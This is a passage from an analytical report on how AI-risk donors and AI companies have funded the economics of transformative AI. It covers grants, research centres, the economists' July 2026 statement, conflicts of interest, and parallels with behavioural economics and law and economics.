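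With all ten years of cost included, the first dollar of safety spending in the main case returns about 42 cents, so the best amount to spend is zero. Jones's recommendations would then apply to risks ten times larger, so spending 15.8% of GDP would be right for an initial risk of 10%, and 8.3% for a risk of 5%.

This correction still leaves a case for heavy spending, because many experts believe in risks of that size. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But the correction weakens his claim that people who care only about themselves should want large safety budgets even if the risk is 1%. At that level of risk, the answer depends on how much weight society gives future generations. With the modest weight in the last row of the table, optimal spending in the corrected model is about 2.7%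 of GDP. Longtermism therefore matters more to the result than Jones suggests, though someone who accepts the researchers' estimates can still justify heavy spending without it.

Agrawal and colleagues repeat the baseline figure of about 16% in their introduction and present the paper as a rigorous justification for large safety budgets. Jones was more cautious in Gilson (2026), an article for Stanford's business school, where he said he couldn't give an exact figure.

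The formula also assumes that safety spending can never make matters worse. Some research meant to make AI safer also makes it more capable, and a sudden increase in funding could pay for badly chosen projects. Nobody has good evidence on how much risk a billion dollars removes, so ξ and f are guesses. Jones tries a wide range of values for both, which shows how much the results depend on them but doesn't establish which values are correct.

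In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner calculated the largest fixed fraction of consumption that society should be willing to give up every year, forever, to guarantee a good outcome from AI. They found that it is at least 10%, even if the chance of disaster is near the low end of AI experts' estimates. Jones, by contrast, looked for the best amount to spend when money can buy only partial safety. Growiec and Prettner also assume that AI raises growth to 30% a year, which makes the future much more valuable and so more worth protecting.

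Jones also discusses who should pay for safety, which neither calculation covers. He points out that AI companies impose risks on everyone else, so they will probably spend too little on safety unless governments intervene. He ends by asking whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research.

Jones thanked several people in the donors' circle for their comments, including Trammell, Korinek and Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about existential risk. He also thanked people outside it, including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two of the best-known labour economists. He cited Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy and both versions of *Existential Risk and Growth* that had appeared by then, so work that donors had paid for was cited in a mainstream volume.

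Other economists soon began working on related problems. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites both of Jones's papers on AI risk and several newer ones, including *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Koh and the game theorist Drew Fudenberg.

### The centre at Virginia

In August 2025, a few weeks before the conference, Korinek launched the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative (EconTAI) at the University of Virginia. The university's *UVA Economics Professor Named to TIME's List of Most Influential People* describes it as the first research centre devoted to preparing the economy for AI that may match or exceed human intelligence. Basil Halperin and Lee Lockwood joined him there.

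The university's College and Graduate School of Arts & Sciences supported the launch. The announcement gives no budget and names no outside donor. Six months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published a record of its grant for Korinek's research, which doesn't mention a centre. Some of that money may have helped prepare the launch, or all of it may have gone to separate projects.

EconTAI started small. In a job advertisement, *Manager, Economics of Transformative AI Initiative*, the University of Virginia offered $30,000 to $40,000 a year for a part-time manager and said the job might become full-time. But the college's support matters more than the amount suggests, because a university that pays for a centre from its own budget has some reason to keep it going when a grant ends.

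Seven months after the launch, Korinek went on leave to join Anthropic. The company announced his move as part of its new Anthropic Institute, which launched on 11 March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). The institute combines three of the company's research teams under Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Anthropic assigned Korinek to lead a study of how transformative AI could change the nature of economic activity. By July he was the company's head of Transformative AI Economic Studies.

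Anthropic had already appointed Korinek to its Economic Advisory Council in June 2025. Zoë Hitzig, who had co-written the conference paper on central planning with Brynjolfsson, joined the Anthropic Institute at the same time as Korinek. She had previously worked at OpenAI.

An economist inside an AI company can see how customers use its systems and what its next models can do, sometimes long before anyone outside. Anthropic says the institute will report candidly on what it learns. But the company decides what its staff may publish, and it profits from the technology they study. A professor with tenure can more easily publish results that an AI company would dislike.

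It is unclear how the centre has fared since Korinek's departure. Darden's profile of Korinek lists him as its faculty director, but the page has no date, and the university hasn't announced an acting director. Halperin and Lockwood both have posts at Virginia and could keep the research going. Because the centre has one well-known founder and a part-time manager, its work could easily slow down during a long leave, although Korinek's position at Anthropic might help it find data and visitors.

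OpenAI's Economist in Residence programme brings in professors part-time to lead their own research. OpenAI lists economists and information systems researchers from Northwestern, Carnegie Mellon and the Wharton School, all of whom keep their university posts.

### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026, Brynjolfsson, Agrawal and Korinek published a short statement with Tom Cunningham, a researcher at the non-profit METR, which measures what AI systems can do. More than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it, including sixteen Nobel laureates, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, counted fifteen laureates.

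The whole statement is four sentences long. It makes three claims:

- AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years.
- The result could be an economic transformation bigger than the Industrial Revolution and much faster. Many people could lose their jobs, but living standards could also rise a great deal.
- Economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to steer AI so that it complements people and benefits society.

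The second claim is very close to Karnofsky's 2016 definition of transformative AI for Open Philanthropy, with the emphasis on speed that Brynjolfsson and colleagues later added. Few prominent economists would have publicly endorsed such a claim ten years earlier.

The signatories came from varied backgrounds. The Decoder lists Acemoglu, Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke among the laureates who signed. Signatories from AI companies included OpenAI finance chief Sarah Friar, Google DeepMind chief scientist Jeff Dean and Anthropic's Clark. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reports that the number of signatures approached 2,000 within days, with support from people on the political left and right and from former government officials.

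The statement's cautious wording helps to explain why such a broad range of economists signed it. Someone can accept that AI "may" become much more powerful and "could" transform the economy while thinking it unlikely. Acemoglu had calculated in 2024 that the automation then expected would add little to growth. His comment on the statement argued for redirecting AI to serve workers and society, a case he could make whatever growth he expected. The signatures therefore show that leading economists now take the possibility seriously, but not that most of them expect it. Fortune (2026) interpreted the statement as an admission that the profession is "flying blind".

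The statement also doesn't mention extinction or loss of control over AI, the dangers that led the AI risk donors to take an interest in economics. Job loss is the only risk it names. Associated Press (2026) quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who signed the statement, as worrying that market forces would leave most citizens behind.

No AI risk donor is known to have paid for the statement. Stanford's lab coordinated it, and a text of four sentences costs little to produce. Donors may have contributed earlier, through grants to two of the four organisers and probably through the Asilomar workshop. But those two economists were already well known and might have organised much the same statement anyway.

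*UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) traces some of the ideas in the economists' statement to a December 2025 conference on business ethics at the Darden School. Korinek argued there that AI could reshape the economy quickly, and discussed what this would mean for jobs, inequality and education.

### Money from the AI companies

Two pledges in 2026 changed the scale of funding for research on AI and the economy. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, committed an initial $250 million, and Anthropic committed $200 million. Their total is more than 20 times what Open Philanthropy had awarded to Neil Thompson's group at MIT, and more than 600 times the four grants to Korinek and Stanford combined.

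Siddarth and Zaremba, in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, set out three purposes for the OpenAI Foundation's money:

- Better measurement and forecasting of AI's effects, including labour statistics that follow wages, job changes and what firms do.
- Help for workers and communities during the transition, such as wage insurance, retraining and easier access to unemployment benefits.
- New ways to share income if wages become a much smaller part of it, such as public wealth funds or taxes on exceptional profits.

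The third purpose is the closest to the economics of transformative AI, because it concerns a world where machines do much more of the work. The foundation is also interested in simulated economies populated by AI agents, a method Brynjolfsson and colleagues had proposed in their agenda. The $250 million covers research, practical help for workers, and projects the foundation will run itself.

In March OpenAI had promised to invest at least $1 billion through the foundation over the following year in AI-related projects, including life sciences work and community programmes, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Foundation commits $250 million to help workers, economies navigate AI disruption*. The foundation planned to announce its first economic projects later in 2026.

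Anthropic announced its Economic Futures Research Fund on 10 June 2026, along with policy proposals for three situations, in which American unemployment reaches 5%, 10% or an unprecedented level. *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (Anthropic, 2026) cites the paper on the transition to AGI by Korinek and his former student Donghyun Suh. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic also promised $150 million for a fellowship to help people early in their careers spread the benefits of AI to American communities, but the fellowship is not a research programme.

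Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) lists the fund's five priorities: how firms introduce AI, how workers move between jobs, income support for people whom AI displaces, ways to give workers a stake in AI's profits, and public investment. Anthropic wants large experiments on these questions. Researchers might, for example, randomly assign differently designed AI systems to workplaces, pay some people an income for several years, or guarantee jobs to the long-term unemployed.

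Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million. The fund won't make grants below $1 million or consider individuals applying on their own behalf. Anthropic's earlier programme awarded grants of $10,000 to $50,000, and the company found it couldn't manage many small grants at once. The new minimum is larger than the four grants to Korinek and Stanford combined. A theorist who needs a year's salary, or an organiser who wants to repeat Trammell's summer course, would need another funder.

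These sums are pledges, so it is not yet clear how much will reach universities. They also come from companies with an interest in the results. Researchers who run an experiment on retraining take the arrival of powerful AI as given and study how to soften its effects, whereas Jones, in his earlier paper, studied whether society should use such AI at all. Neither company lists that question among its priorities. Researchers might still reach conclusions that the companies dislike, for example that governments should tax AI companies heavily, and both companies have said they are willing to study such taxes.

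### What Coefficient Giving funds now

Coefficient Giving still includes the economics of AI in its capacity-building funding call. In June 2026 it opened a second source of funding through the part of its programme traditionally devoted to global health and poverty.

In *Coefficient Giving RFP* (2026), Deena Mousa invited proposals on health and wellbeing in a world with transformative AI. Mousa argued that philanthropists working on global health had mostly assumed that the future would resemble the past. AI might produce decades of medical progress in a few years, and the main obstacle for poor countries would then be getting treatments approved and delivered rather than discovering them.

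The economic part of the call describes two possibilities. In one, AI causes explosive growth and makes it technically possible to end global poverty quickly, but the poor might not share in the gains. In the other, AI removes work that has helped many countries escape poverty. Companies in rich countries might bring factories home and use AI for the call-centre and software work they now buy from countries such as India. A young and growing population would then become a burden instead of an advantage, because fewer people would have wages to tax.

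Grants could range from a few thousand dollars to $10 million and would usually last two years. Mousa's examples included a quarterly tracker of AI's effect on jobs in countries that sell outsourced services, a policy fellowship inside a government, and a map of the obstacles between discovering a drug and selling it. She was more interested in getting people to work on these problems than in paying for research projects they had already specified, and she welcomed applicants who had never worked on AI. The call closed on 21 August 2026.

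Mousa excluded work mainly about extinction and other catastrophes, leaving it to Coefficient Giving's Navigating Transformative AI fund. The organisation judged these proposals by how much they would improve health and incomes, as it does with its other global health grants. The money should therefore not be counted as spending on AI risk, but the call shows that concern about transformative AI has spread within the organisation beyond the staff who first worked on it.

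A paper like Jones's would fit poorly with any of these open programmes. Anthropic wants its fund to support large trials, the health call excluded catastrophic risk and required a clear path to practical results, and the capacity-building call mostly excludes research. Jones has a Stanford salary and didn't need a grant to write the paper, but a younger economist with the same question might need one.

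## Lasting subfield or small circle: testing the two accounts

The argument that AI risk donors created a lasting subfield begins in 2016, when Open Philanthropy's leader defined transformative AI. Open Philanthropy then funded the Oxford institute where Philip Trammell began his work on growth, and very probably funded the Asilomar workshop of March 2024. Discussions at the workshop helped Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal with their research agenda. Within two years of drafting it, the three had organised an NBER conference, edited a book and persuaded sixteen Nobel laureates to sign a public warning. The grants were small, but they came when few other funders cared about the subject, and much larger funders have since arrived.

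A sceptic could instead say that the donors paid for only about a dozen people, some of whom are now moving to AI companies. The same three economists wrote the agenda, ran the conference and organised the statement. Trammell and Halperin went from the Global Priorities Institute to Brynjolfsson's lab, and the summer course there taught papers by many of the donors' earlier fellows. The institute has since closed, and the course didn't run in 2026. Famous economists who wrote one conference paper or signed a four-sentence statement may go back to their usual subjects.

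The two accounts differ mainly on what would happen if the donors stopped paying. Five marks of a lasting subfield help to answer that:

- Work continues when a grant ends.
- Several independent funders pay for it.
- Universities give permanent posts to people who do it.
- General economics journals publish it.
- New people keep arriving.

### What the donors spent

Public records give amounts for seven grants from AI risk donors to named economists or projects that they ran.

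| Year | Recipient and purpose | Donor | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Michael Webb, taxes under automation | Future of Life Institute | $76,318 |
| 2016 | Robin Hanson, AI scenarios | Open Philanthropy | $277,435 |
| 2021 | Anton Korinek, online course | Long-Term Future Fund | $71,500 |
| 2023 | Stanford workshop, with Brynjolfsson's lab | Open Philanthropy | $120,000 |
| 2024 | Erik Brynjolfsson, research at Stanford | Jaan Tallinn | $400,000 |
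| 2025 | Anton Korinek, research | Future of Life Institute | $109,564 |
| 2025 | Philip Trammell, summer course | Open Philanthropy | $165,000 |
| **Total** | | | **$1,219,817** |

This comes to a little over $100,000 a year, less than a leading American university pays one junior economics professor. More than half went to Hanson and Brynjolfsson, who had both been writing about computers and the economy for many years. Only about a fifth paid for courses. The total leaves out support of unknown size, such as Open Philanthropy's funding for Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper on existential risk, and any grants whose recipients the donors don't name.

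Other spending was far larger.

| Spending | Amount | Compared with the seven grants |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grants to the Global Priorities Institute, 2018–23 | $17.6 million | 14 times |
| Open Philanthropy's awards to Neil Thompson's group at MIT, 2020–25 | $20.3 million | 17 times |
| Pledges by the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic, 2026 | $450 million | About 370 times |

Very little of the institute's money can have gone to the economics of transformative AI. Of the roughly 140 papers in economics and philosophy on its final list, only six, about 4%, are economics papers about AI or about growth and human survival. If spending were proportional to the number of papers, those six would account for about $0.7 million of Open Philanthropy's grants. The estimate is crude because papers differ in cost and three of the six have no author on the institute's staff.

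Adding that share to the seven grants gives about $2 million over a decade. Including Thompson's group would raise the total to about $22 million, and including the rest of the Oxford institute would raise it to $39 million. A critic who says donors poured money into this subject and a donor who says they spent very little could therefore both be using accurate figures. The $2 million figure is the better measure of support for economists who model growth, wages and risk. The $22 million figure makes sense if you also count data on algorithms and computing costs.

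### The people who recur

The Asilomar workshop, the summer course, the NBER volume and the July 2026 statement were the subject's most visible joint projects. At least six people had some part in two or more of them.

| Person | Asilomar workshop | Summer course | NBER volume | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erik Brynjolfsson | His lab very probably helped to organise it | Lecturer | Editor and author | Organiser |
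| Anton Korinek | Lists it on his CV | None | Editor and author | Organiser |
| Ajay Agrawal | Thanks its participants | None | Editor and author | Organiser |
| Charles Jones | Unknown | Lecturer | Author | Unknown |
| Tomás Aguirre | Unknown | Supplied slides | Author | Unknown |
| Joseph Stiglitz | Unknown | None | Author | Signatory |

Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal ran the NBER conference and were three of the four organisers of the statement. If all three had turned to other work in 2024, it isn't obvious who would have taken their place.

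The volume's authors were a much wider group. In their introduction, Agrawal and colleagues name 28 authors for the sixteen papers, two of which have further co-authors. Of those 28, 22 took no part in teaching the course and don't appear among the statement's organisers or the signatories mentioned in news reports. The course drew on a different and mostly younger group. Its page shows that 12 people gave lectures or supplied slides. Of these, only Brynjolfsson, Jones and Aguirre also wrote for the volume.

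Another collection, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2*, came out in December 2025. It has 21 essays on transformative AI by 31 contributors, nine of whom had also written for the NBER volume. The others include the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. David Autor, the MIT labour economist, wrote with Neil Thompson, so at least one leading economist outside the donors' circle now works with a group that Open Philanthropy has largely funded.

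Some of the overlap is older than the donors' grants. The NBER's list of participants for its September 2020 conference on AI includes Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Susan Athey, and Korinek and Stiglitz had a paper on the programme. All five wrote for the 2025 volume. They were already part of a conference series with Sloan Foundation funding before Korinek received his first grant from an AI risk donor in April 2021.

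These counts are minimums, because the names of most people at Asilomar aren't public and the statement's full list probably includes more of the NBER authors. Even a fuller count wouldn't show why the same people recur. Donors may have made Brynjolfsson and Korinek prominent in the subject, or may have chosen them because they were already prominent. The counts also don't measure how much a person's research has changed. They would be the same whether Athey spent the next decade on AI monopolies or never returned to them.

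### How the subject does on the five marks

Individual economists have mostly carried on after their grants ended. Korinek's online course was still attracting students in 2026, and Trammell took his growth research from Oxford to Stanford. The organisations have done worse, since neither the Oxford institute's economics programme nor the summer course has a known successor. Thompson's group at MIT is still running, but Open Philanthropy funds it, so it hasn't yet had to continue without a grant.

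The subject has more funders than it had in 2020. The Sloan Foundation is the most clearly independent of them, because its endowment comes from a former head of General Motors and it supported economic research long before AI was a widespread concern. The University of Virginia supports Korinek's centre. The Digitalist Papers had support from Stanford and from an organisation focused on people's control of their data online, as Project Liberty Institute (2025) announced in *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases “The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2”*. Microsoft supports the NBER's work on AI alongside Sloan, but it has a financial interest in the findings because it is a large shareholder in OpenAI.

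Permanent posts are the weakest part of the record, because none of the economists whom the donors supported clearly won one for work on transformative AI. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Charles Jones had earned senior posts with work on other subjects before the donors took an interest in them. Halperin is an assistant professor, but his main paper on the job market was about monetary policy. Trammell is a research scholar, not a professor.

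General journals have published some of the central papers. Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity appeared in *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*, and Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* in *American Economic Review: Insights*. Neither had a traceable grant from an AI risk donor. *Existential Risk and Growth*, which Open Philanthropy supported, was still a working paper six years after its first version. Its authors may have preferred to keep improving it, and economics journals are slow. An NBER volume is prestigious, but its editors invite most of the authors, so a chapter in one is weaker evidence of acceptance than a paper that anonymous referees have approved.

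New people have arrived, both among the NBER authors and among the doctoral students at the summer course. Axios described a debate among economists over how society should respond to AI. That debate had barely begun when the first grants went out. It is much less certain how many of the newcomers will stay. Counting dissertations on transformative AI around 2030 would test this better than counting signatures now.

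By these measures, the subject has grown well beyond a circle that depends on AI risk donors. But economics departments don't yet hire specifically for it, and most subfields sustain themselves through such hiring.

### What would have happened without the donors

None of this proves that the donors caused the growth. The Sloan Foundation has the best claim to have created the meeting place. Shane Greenstein, an economist at Harvard, founded the NBER's programme on digital economics with Sloan's support, and the 2025 conference took place within it. The NBER lists a Sloan grant for the conference, and the grant number includes the year 2023. If that is the year of the award, Sloan had committed the money before economists met at Asilomar in March 2024. But the grant may have been for AI and digitisation in general, in which case the organisers still had to decide to spend part of it on transformative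 AI.

Economists had also been coming to the subject on their own. Hanson, Nordhaus, Korinek, and Aghion and his co-authors all took it up without a known grant from these donors, and the donors' grantees built on their work.

Progress in AI itself was probably the strongest influence. In their 2024 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. In 2020 the median forecaster expected a general AI system, able to outperform most people at a wide range of mental and physical tasks, in 2062. The date had moved to 2042 by 2022, and to 2032 by late 2024. An economist aged 35 could reasonably ignore a technology that seemed 42 years away, but would expect one that seemed eight years away to affect most of their career.

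Even the statement's main recommendation, to steer AI towards complementing people, did not come from the literature on existential risk. Noah Smith, an economics writer, refused to sign the statement because he didn't want to lend his name to whatever policies the organisers might propose later. In his newsletter, Noahpinion, he traced the recommendation to *Power and Progress*, a book by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. Brynjolfsson had made a similar argument in a 2022 essay on the dangers of building machines that imitate people.

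A grant more plausibly made the difference where no ordinary funder wanted the work, and Trammell is the best example. In 2018 few economics departments would have paid a new graduate to study growth under transformative AI, or whether growth makes extinction more likely. The Global Priorities Institute employed him, though his early projects were mostly about other things. He later wrote the growth review with Korinek and taught the summer course. He might have become an economist anyway, but he could easily have chosen another subject.

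The summer course also depended on outside money, and might not have run without Open Philanthropy's gift. The case that funding made a difference is weaker for the Asilomar workshop, because Brynjolfsson's lab had other supporters and could probably have found $120,000 elsewhere. The three economists could also have written their agenda without a meeting, though the workshop may have improved it or brought it forward by some months. The effect of Tallinn's gift is harder to judge, because Brynjolfsson might have done the same work without it.

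Without the donors, economists would probably still have written about jobs, taxes and growth under very advanced AI by 2026, though perhaps a year or two later than they did. The work on extinction would probably have been much thinner, because it relied more on people who had passed through donor-funded institutions and it had fewer other sources of money. Charles Jones might have written his two papers anyway, but with less earlier work to build on. Other economists have also taken up extinction less than any other part of the subject. Only one of the sixteen NBER papers is mainly about it, and the statement leaves it out.

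Trammell's course chose its students from a pool of applicants, so somebody could compare those who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out, and see which group wrote more about transformative AI five years later. Both groups would have started with a similar interest in the subject, so the comparison would be far more informative than a list of successful alumni, although the groups would be small.

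### Donors' holdings in AI companies

Money from AI companies could make the subject less dependent on its early donors if the companies and donors are separate, but the two groups have several financial and personal ties.

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna later moved their stake, worth about $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle that will reinvest its returns, according to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025). They had also donated $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit arm in 2017, but received no shares in return.

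The stake in Anthropic, estimated at $500 million before February 2026, is probably worth much more now. Investors valued the company at $380 billion that February and, according to Fortune (2026), at $965 billion in May. A stake worth $500 million at the February valuation would have been worth about $1.3 billion in May, and the company was worth less than $380 billion when the estimate was made. New share issues or sales would reduce the figure. The stake is still a tiny fraction of Anthropic, too small to give Moskovitz and Tuna control over what its economists study.

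The organisations also have personal ties. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy when it adopted the idea of transformative AI, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its work on preventing disease. TNW reported that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Semafor that the two organisations compare notes.

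The companies' owners may soon give more money to the older donors. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued that pledge at $37.8 billion when the company was worth $380 billion. At the May valuation, it would be worth about $96 billion. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and predicts that it will be one of the two main vehicles for the new philanthropy, along with the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, according to the Belarusian news site Charter 97's *OpenAI вложит $250 млн в исследование воздействия ИИ на экономику* (2026).

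Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Coefficient Giving still make separate decisions, so an economist rejected by one can apply to the others. But their resources could shrink together, so they protect the field less than funders with unrelated sources of wealth would. If AI shares lost half their value, the OpenAI Foundation's assets, the Anthropic founders' pledges and the Moskovitz stake would all fall, and Anthropic would have a reason to cut its research fund. Coefficient Giving would suffer less than the others, because most of its money has come from Facebook shares. Sloan's endowment and professors' salaries would be safer still.

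A shareholder could also prefer some conclusions to others, since research that justified a long pause in AI development or a heavy tax on chips could lower Anthropic's value. In a paper Open Philanthropy supported, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress usually improves humanity's chance of survival, which an investor in AI might welcome. But Aschenbrenner had reached much the same conclusion in 2019, two years before Anthropic existed, which counts against any suspicion that the investment influenced the paper. Open Philanthropy's grants to Hanson and its first grants to the Oxford institute also predate the company.

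The conflict is more direct for the money promised in 2026, because the companies themselves, or a foundation that owns part of one, will choose the research. Organisations that employ economists differ on whether to take money from AI companies. METR, where the statement's co-organiser Tom Cunningham works, told Transformer that it takes none from the companies or their executives. Epoch AI, which employs Trammell, accepts money from large AI companies.

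### What critics say about the donors' influence

Published criticism of the donors is mostly about AI safety organisations and hardly mentions economics, but much of it would apply to economics too. Transformer warns of groupthink, because many of the people who monitor AI companies share a worldview with those companies' staff, and billions of dollars from Anthropic's employees would make that worldview more prominent. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so the donor's money evidently doesn't prevent criticism of the donor.

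Coefficient Giving accepts part of the charge. In an October 2025 post, it acknowledged that it provides a concentrated share of the philanthropic money for AI safety and asked other donors to "correct our blind spots". The post is candid but doesn't reduce the concentration, and new donors who follow its advice would make the concentration worse.

In economics, there is little sign that donors told anyone what to write. Most of the research agenda and most of the summer course covered ordinary economic questions. The Global Priorities Institute employed David Thorstad, whose criticism Trammell and Aschenbrenner answered with a new model. A closed circle would probably not pay its critics or change its models in response to them.

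Donors can still influence a field through their choice of people. Asya Bergal supported Korinek's course partly because he seemed likely to present longtermist ideas carefully. That is a sensible criterion for a donor, but an equally able economist who thought those ideas mistaken might have had less chance of a grant. The effect would be visible only in the mix of people who could afford to work on the subject, not in any single paper, and no data exist on the economists whom donors turned down.

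Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, makes the stronger accusation that Coefficient Giving serves Anthropic's interests and refuses to fund her organisation for that reason. Berger told Semafor, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Donors reject most applicants, for many reasons, so a refusal alone doesn't support Elmore's explanation. But the suspicion will be harder to answer if Anthropic's founders become major contributors to Coefficient Giving.

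TNW raises the practical worry that the budget for examining AI would fall with the value of AI companies. In a crash, economists would have much to study, including the effects on jobs and investment, but the companies' foundations would have less money to give them.

### Two earlier fields that foundations helped to build

Foundations have helped establish new fields on the border of economics before. Behavioural economics, which uses psychology to explain how people depart from rational choice, is the closer parallel. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had already published their theory of choice under risk in the leading journal *Econometrica* in 1979. In the early 1980s Eric Wanner, a psychologist at the Sloan Foundation, asked them how he could bring the two disciplines together. Kahneman recalled in his Nobel autobiography that they saw no honest way to spend a lot of money on it. They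 advised Wanner to support the few economists willing to listen.

Wanner's first grant let one of those economists, Richard Thaler, spend the 1984–85 academic year with Kahneman in Vancouver. In 1986 Wanner became president of the Russell Sage Foundation, which funds social science, and took the programme with him. It paid for working groups, visits and small research grants of a few thousand dollars each. From 1994 it also ran a two-week summer school for about 30 graduate students, held every other year for more than two decades. Two younger economists, David Laibson and Matthew Rabin, later took over the teaching. Kahneman won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002 and Thaler in 2017.

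The AI risk donors' grants to economists look much like Wanner's. They were small, they mostly went to people already interested, and a two-week course for graduate students followed about ten years after the first one. But Russell Sage kept its summer school going until former students could run it, whereas the Stanford course has so far taken place only once. Behavioural economists could also test their ideas in a laboratory within weeks. Funding can't give economists of transformative AI the same advantage, because nobody can run an experiment on an economy in which machines do all the work.

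The John M. Olin Foundation spent about $68 million on law and economics, the use of economic reasoning to analyse legal rules. That is roughly 56 times the total of the seven grants, even before adjusting for inflation. The money paid for centres, fellowships and professors' research at Chicago, Harvard, Yale, Stanford and other leading law schools. The foundation spent all its money, as its founder had wished, and closed in 2005. Centres it had supported at Harvard and Chicago continued after it closed.

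Ronald Coase published his article on social cost in 1960, and Richard Posner's textbook appeared in 1973, so the field's early ideas came before most of Olin's spending. Olin gave the field a lasting place in law schools, which train judges, lawyers and the next generation of professors. AI risk donors supported one comparable institution, at Oxford, but it was mainly for philosophers and lasted seven years.

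Olin's record also gives critics of donor influence some of their best evidence. Olin helped fund short economics courses for American judges, which about two-fifths of federal judges had attended by 1990. The economists Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu later compared judges' decisions before and after they attended, and found that judges used more economic language afterwards and ruled against regulators more often. The teachers included respected economists and the courses covered standard material, yet the donor's choice of what to teach, and to whom, seems to have changed how courts decided cases. Economists now advise governments on AI, so a donor who chooses which of them to support could have a similar effect without asking for a particular conclusion.

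Both foundations stayed with their subjects for about twenty years or more. By that standard, the economics of transformative AI is at a middle stage, about where behavioural economics was when its summer school began. But both cases are well-known successes. Foundations have also backed new fields that faded, and few people write histories of those, so these two examples are weak evidence of how often this kind of spending works.
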